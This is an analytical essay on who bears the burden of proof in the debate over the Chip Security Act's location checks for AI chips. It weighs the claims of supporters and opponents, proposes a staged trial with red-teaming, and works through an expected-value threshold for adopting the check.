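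### Whoever claims security must prove it

Security engineers customarily give the duty to the designers, for roughly these reasons:

1. A security claim covers every attack available to the attackers in the threat model.
2. Attackers can choose whichever attack works, and they need not reveal it beforehand.
3. If nobody knows of an attack, the reason may be that nobody has looked hard enough.
4. People should therefore treat a mechanism as insecure until its designers offer good evidence that it is secure.

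Herley quotes a textbook version of the second step: "An intruder must be expected to use any available means of penetration." He also quotes the computer scientist Fred Schneider, who says a secure system must defend against all possible attacks, "including those unknown to the defender".

The best objection to making designers prove that a check is secure is that they could never finish. No amount of testing would satisfy Schneider's definition, so a critic could win every argument without doing any work. The claim that a check is insecure can be unfalsifiable, and Herley complains that people who make such claims try to "evade or reverse the burden of proof". He gives "a sufficiently motivated attacker" as an example of a condition too vague to test. Whenever the check survives an attack, the critic can say that the attacker was not motivated enough.

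A regulator can answer most of this objection by setting the standard of proof in advance. The designers keep the burden of proof, but the regulator specifies which attackers the check must withstand and how thorough an unsuccessful search for attacks must be. Once the designers have met that standard, a critic has to identify an attack that the search missed or a false assumption. The rule covers only whether people may call the check secure, and a check with known weaknesses may still be worth having.

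### Whoever wants a new mandate must prove it works

Opponents of the Chip Security Act rely on a rule about laws. The trade associations that wrote to Congress in July 2025 wanted it to give enforcement agencies more resources first and to treat technology requirements as a last resort. Any technical solution, they said, should pass thorough tests in real conditions and prove highly secure and scalable before it became law. Their case runs roughly as follows:

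1. A mandate imposes costs on companies and customers who have done nothing wrong.
2. Congress may find a mandate hard to withdraw, even if it fails.
3. Officials have other tools that they have not fully used, such as more investigators.
4. Supporters should therefore prove that a mechanism works before Congress requires it.

This argument is strongest when a security measure imposes a continuing burden. Herley points out that such measures waste the most if they are mistaken. Writing a firmware update is largely a one-off expense, but false alarms would take up honest owners' time for as long as the mandate lasted.

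However, the associations' rule doesn't apply to the existing arrangements. CSET's Feldgoise told Tavenner that indictments and journalists have exposed more than ten schemes for smuggling AI chips, and that the current system is struggling. Nobody has proved that today's inspections are highly secure and scalable, and the dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that they are not. Nor did the associations show that extra investigators would catch more smugglers than location checks. If only new measures have to meet the standard, a failing policy can continue indefinitely because its replacement is promising but unproven. A fairer rule would judge both by the same measure, such as the number of diverted chips found per million dollars spent.

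### Whoever would leave a known harm in place must justify delay

In their fact sheet, supporters say that "delay is dangerous". They cite an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 chips, worth $5 billion to $7 billion, to China in 2024. They reason roughly like this:

1. Smuggling is doing serious harm now.
2. A location check would prevent some of it.
3. Every month without the check therefore allows harm that officials could have prevented.
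4. Opponents should therefore show that a delay would do more good than harm.

Some supporters would allow very little delay. Rehman thinks the bill's time limits are far too long and wants campaigners to press the Commerce Department to act well before they expire.

The weak point is the second step. At 140,000 chips a year, smugglers move about 11,700 a month. If a check would stop 20 percent of them, waiting six months for a study would let through 14,000 chips that the check would have stopped. If it would stop 1 percent, the delay would let through 700, and if the smugglers had a class break, possibly none. A legislator can't tell which of these figures is right from the amount of smuggling alone. Without evidence for the second step, the same reasoning would support any proposed remedy, however ineffective.

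Supporters add that chip companies profit from every sale, wherever the chip ends up. That is a reason to discount the industry's predictions, but it is not evidence that a check works. The profit motive also helps show who should disclose evidence. Nvidia knows how well its location software performs. Legislators can't easily find out without its help, so they could reasonably require the company to publish that information, even if supporters still had to prove the overall case.

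### When the Catch-22 argument succeeds

A Catch-22, named after Joseph Heller's novel, is a condition that nobody can meet because its own terms prevent it. Supporters say that opponents have created one by demanding proof at global scale. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. Opponents will not accept a mandate until someone has validated the check across the world's AI chips.
2. Only worldwide deployment could provide that validation.
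3. Only a mandate would bring about worldwide deployment.
4. The opponents' condition therefore rules out a mandate forever, however good the check is.

The conclusion follows from the first three statements, so the argument succeeds if they are true. The first statement may be unfair to the trade associations, which also proposed a review led by NIST. If a favourable review would satisfy them, they are not asking for the impossible.

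Some questions can be answered only by worldwide deployment. A trial on a few thousand chips could not show how customers around the world would react to compulsory tracking, or whether a smuggler could find two chips with nearly identical fingerprints among millions. Supporters are right to complain if opponents insist on this evidence before any mandate. But most of what opponents want to know doesn't require worldwide deployment. A few thousand randomly chosen chips are enough to measure false alarms, engineers can measure any loss of speed on a single server, and a red team can look for firmware flaws with a handful of chips.

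Nvidia has weakened the third. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs and uses reply delays and other server data to judge whether chips are where they should be. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* relays a report that cloud providers there must join a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners. So a chipmaker can create a large deployment through its contracts, although the prospect of a law may have encouraged this one. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) notes that Nvidia has given no start date for its new requirement.

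The trade associations spoke of tens of millions of chips and servers worldwide, so 100,000 GPUs are at most about 1 percent of the total. That is still a very large sample for measuring false alarms, provided the GPUs resemble the others. They may not, because owners who installed the software while it was optional probably have good network connections and nothing to hide.

### A trial in stages

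CSET proposes a testing period in which companies would try location methods of their own choice. This could resolve the dispute, because the test would need only enough evidence to justify a limited start, and its results would inform the later decision about whether to require a particular method.

This would still be a kind of mandate, because companies would have to verify locations somehow from the start. Someone who opposes all mandates would reject it. But it would remove the grounds for opponents' complaint that the government is imposing one untested technology on the whole world, and for supporters' complaint that nobody will let them gather the evidence.

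CSET also wants a single organisation to be responsible for knowing where each chip should be, even after several resales. A trial would depend on this, because without an up-to-date record nobody could tell a smuggled chip from one that its owner had lawfully sold to a company in another country.

Before the trial started, opponents would need to say which results would end their objections, and supporters would need to say which would make them give up a method. Otherwise, opponents could ask for a bigger trial after every success, and supporters could blame every failure on an early version. The two sides could set limits for false alarms, missed test diversions and errors in distance. Voltgrid News reports that CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles at best, so a trial in Malaysia could measure how much worse it is there.

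Even a well-designed trial can miss an attack that smugglers are holding back. A smuggler who has a class break, an attack that works on every chip of the same design, gains little by using it on the few chips in a trial, and might reveal it. The smuggler would gain much more by waiting until officials trust the check. A red team would therefore have to attack the check during the trial.

The committee's version of the bill gives Commerce a year to impose the first requirement, and a short trial could fit into that time. But the bill also requires that techniques be feasible on the day it becomes law. Read literally, this would exclude a technique that became feasible only because engineers improved it during the trial. Commerce would have to consider that technique in its later assessment of stronger mechanisms.

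### How the burden moves

New evidence can pass the duty from one side to the other, but only for the claim it bears on.

| Event | Claim in dispute | Who has to offer evidence next |
|---|---|---|
| A prototype works | Nobody can build this check | Anyone who still says so |
| An attack within the threat model succeeds | This check is secure | The designers |
| The designers announce a repair | The repaired check is secure | Still the designers |
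| The repaired check survives an attack as thorough as the regulator required | The repaired check is secure | Critics, who must identify a specific weakness |

When lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, they said that the necessary technology existed. Newsroom America notes that Nvidia had not publicly confirmed this, so a sceptic could fairly ask for a demonstration. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own software now provide one, and anyone who still says that nobody can build a location check has to explain what is wrong with these examples. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund calls location verification "proven technology", but this is right only in the sense that engineers can build it. Supporters still have to show that it resists cheating, and would have to even if nobody had ever attacked it.

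After a successful attack within the threat model, the designers have to show that the testers made a mistake, or else withdraw the claim.

The burden of proof stays with the designers rather than the critics after a repair, because the repaired check is a new product with a new security claim. The designers can show that the old attack no longer works, but other attacks may still succeed, including some that the repair made possible. For example, the hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose would make a copied key useless, but a smuggler could try to simulate the chip instead.

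Designers can earn more credit for a repair by proving that it removes the cause of a whole class of attacks. There must also be a point at which they have proved enough. If critics could respond to every failed attack by demanding another, requirements would only ever increase, as Herley warned.

### How strong the evidence must be

The three rules give the duty to different people, but none of them fixes the standard. A regulator can work it out from the consequences of being right and wrong. Let *p* be the probability that the mechanism holds, *B* the benefit if it does, *C* the harm if officials rely on it and it fails, and *K* the cost of having it, which someone pays in either case. The expected gain from adopting it is:

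*pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *K*

This is above zero, and the regulator should prefer adopting the mechanism to doing nothing, when:

*p* > (*C* + *K*) ÷ (*B* + *C*)

Suppose *B* is 10 and *K* is 1, in the same unit. (All values here are illustrative.) If officials use a location check only to generate leads, and keep their informants and customs records, a failure might do 4 units of harm. The threshold is then 5 ÷ 14, or about 0.36. If they stop inspecting data centres because they trust the check, a failure might do 40 units of harm, which raises the threshold to 41 ÷ 50, or 0.82. With the same evidence in both cases, a regulator who thinks the check has a 60 percent chance of holding should adopt it for the first use and reject it for the second.

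The regulator could also run a trial first. Suppose the trial costs 1 and always gives the right answer, which is a generous assumption. The regulator then adopts the check only if it holds, and gains 9 when it does. With a 60 percent chance of that, the expected gain after the cost of the trial is 0.6 × 9 − 1 = 4.4.

| Use of the check, with *p* = 0.6 | Adopt now | Trial first, ignoring the cost of delay |
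|---|---|---|
| Leads only (*C* = 4) | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Replacing inspections (*C* = 40) | −11 | 4.4 |

If officials use the check to find leads, a trial is better than adopting the check at once by only 1, so supporters would be right to oppose the trial if the delay did more harm than that. If officials plan to stop inspecting, adopting the check at once is worse than doing nothing, and a trial is worth a much longer wait.

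The harm from a failure also depends on how quickly officials notice it and respond. At a harm of 2 a month, *C* would be 4 if they withdrew the failed check after two months and 40 if they took twenty. Engineers can withdraw a firmware update fairly easily, but a smuggler who has broken the check raises no alarm, so even an easily reversed measure may stay in place long after it has failed. Regular secret test diversions would shorten that time and so lower the standard of proof. Some harm would still be permanent, because officials cannot recover chips that have reached China.

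Promising more can raise the standard that supporters have to meet. In the fact sheet, they say that location tracking would allow more exports to trusted partners. Those exports would add to the benefit if the check holds, but would give smugglers more chips to divert if it fails. If they raised *B* from 10 to 15 and *C* from 4 to 40, the threshold would rise from 0.36 to 0.75. Promising less has the opposite effect. Senator Elizabeth Warren, whom Faisal quotes, wants to tag exported chips "so we can tell what country it goes to". A check is more likely to achieve that than to locate every chip to within 50 miles.

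Opponents can use the formula to argue against the check without predicting that it will fail. Transformer describes a risk that foreign customers will distrust tracked chips. If that distrust raised *K* from 1 to 5, the threshold for the leads-only check would rise from 0.36 to 0.64. Hoefer questions the benefit, because a GPU in Singapore would have the same location whether it served an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. If *B* were 5 instead of 10, with *K* at 1, the threshold would be 0.56. Assessing these objections requires evidence about customers and smugglers, which no prototype or attack can provide.

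For a claim of partial protection, *p* is the probability that the check meets its stated target, such as making smugglers spend at least $5,000 per chip. The regulator has to recalculate the threshold whenever officials start to rely more on the check. If they adopt it for leads, where the threshold is 0.36, and later propose to stop inspecting data centres, they need evidence that meets the 0.82 threshold, and a few years without a known failure may not be enough.
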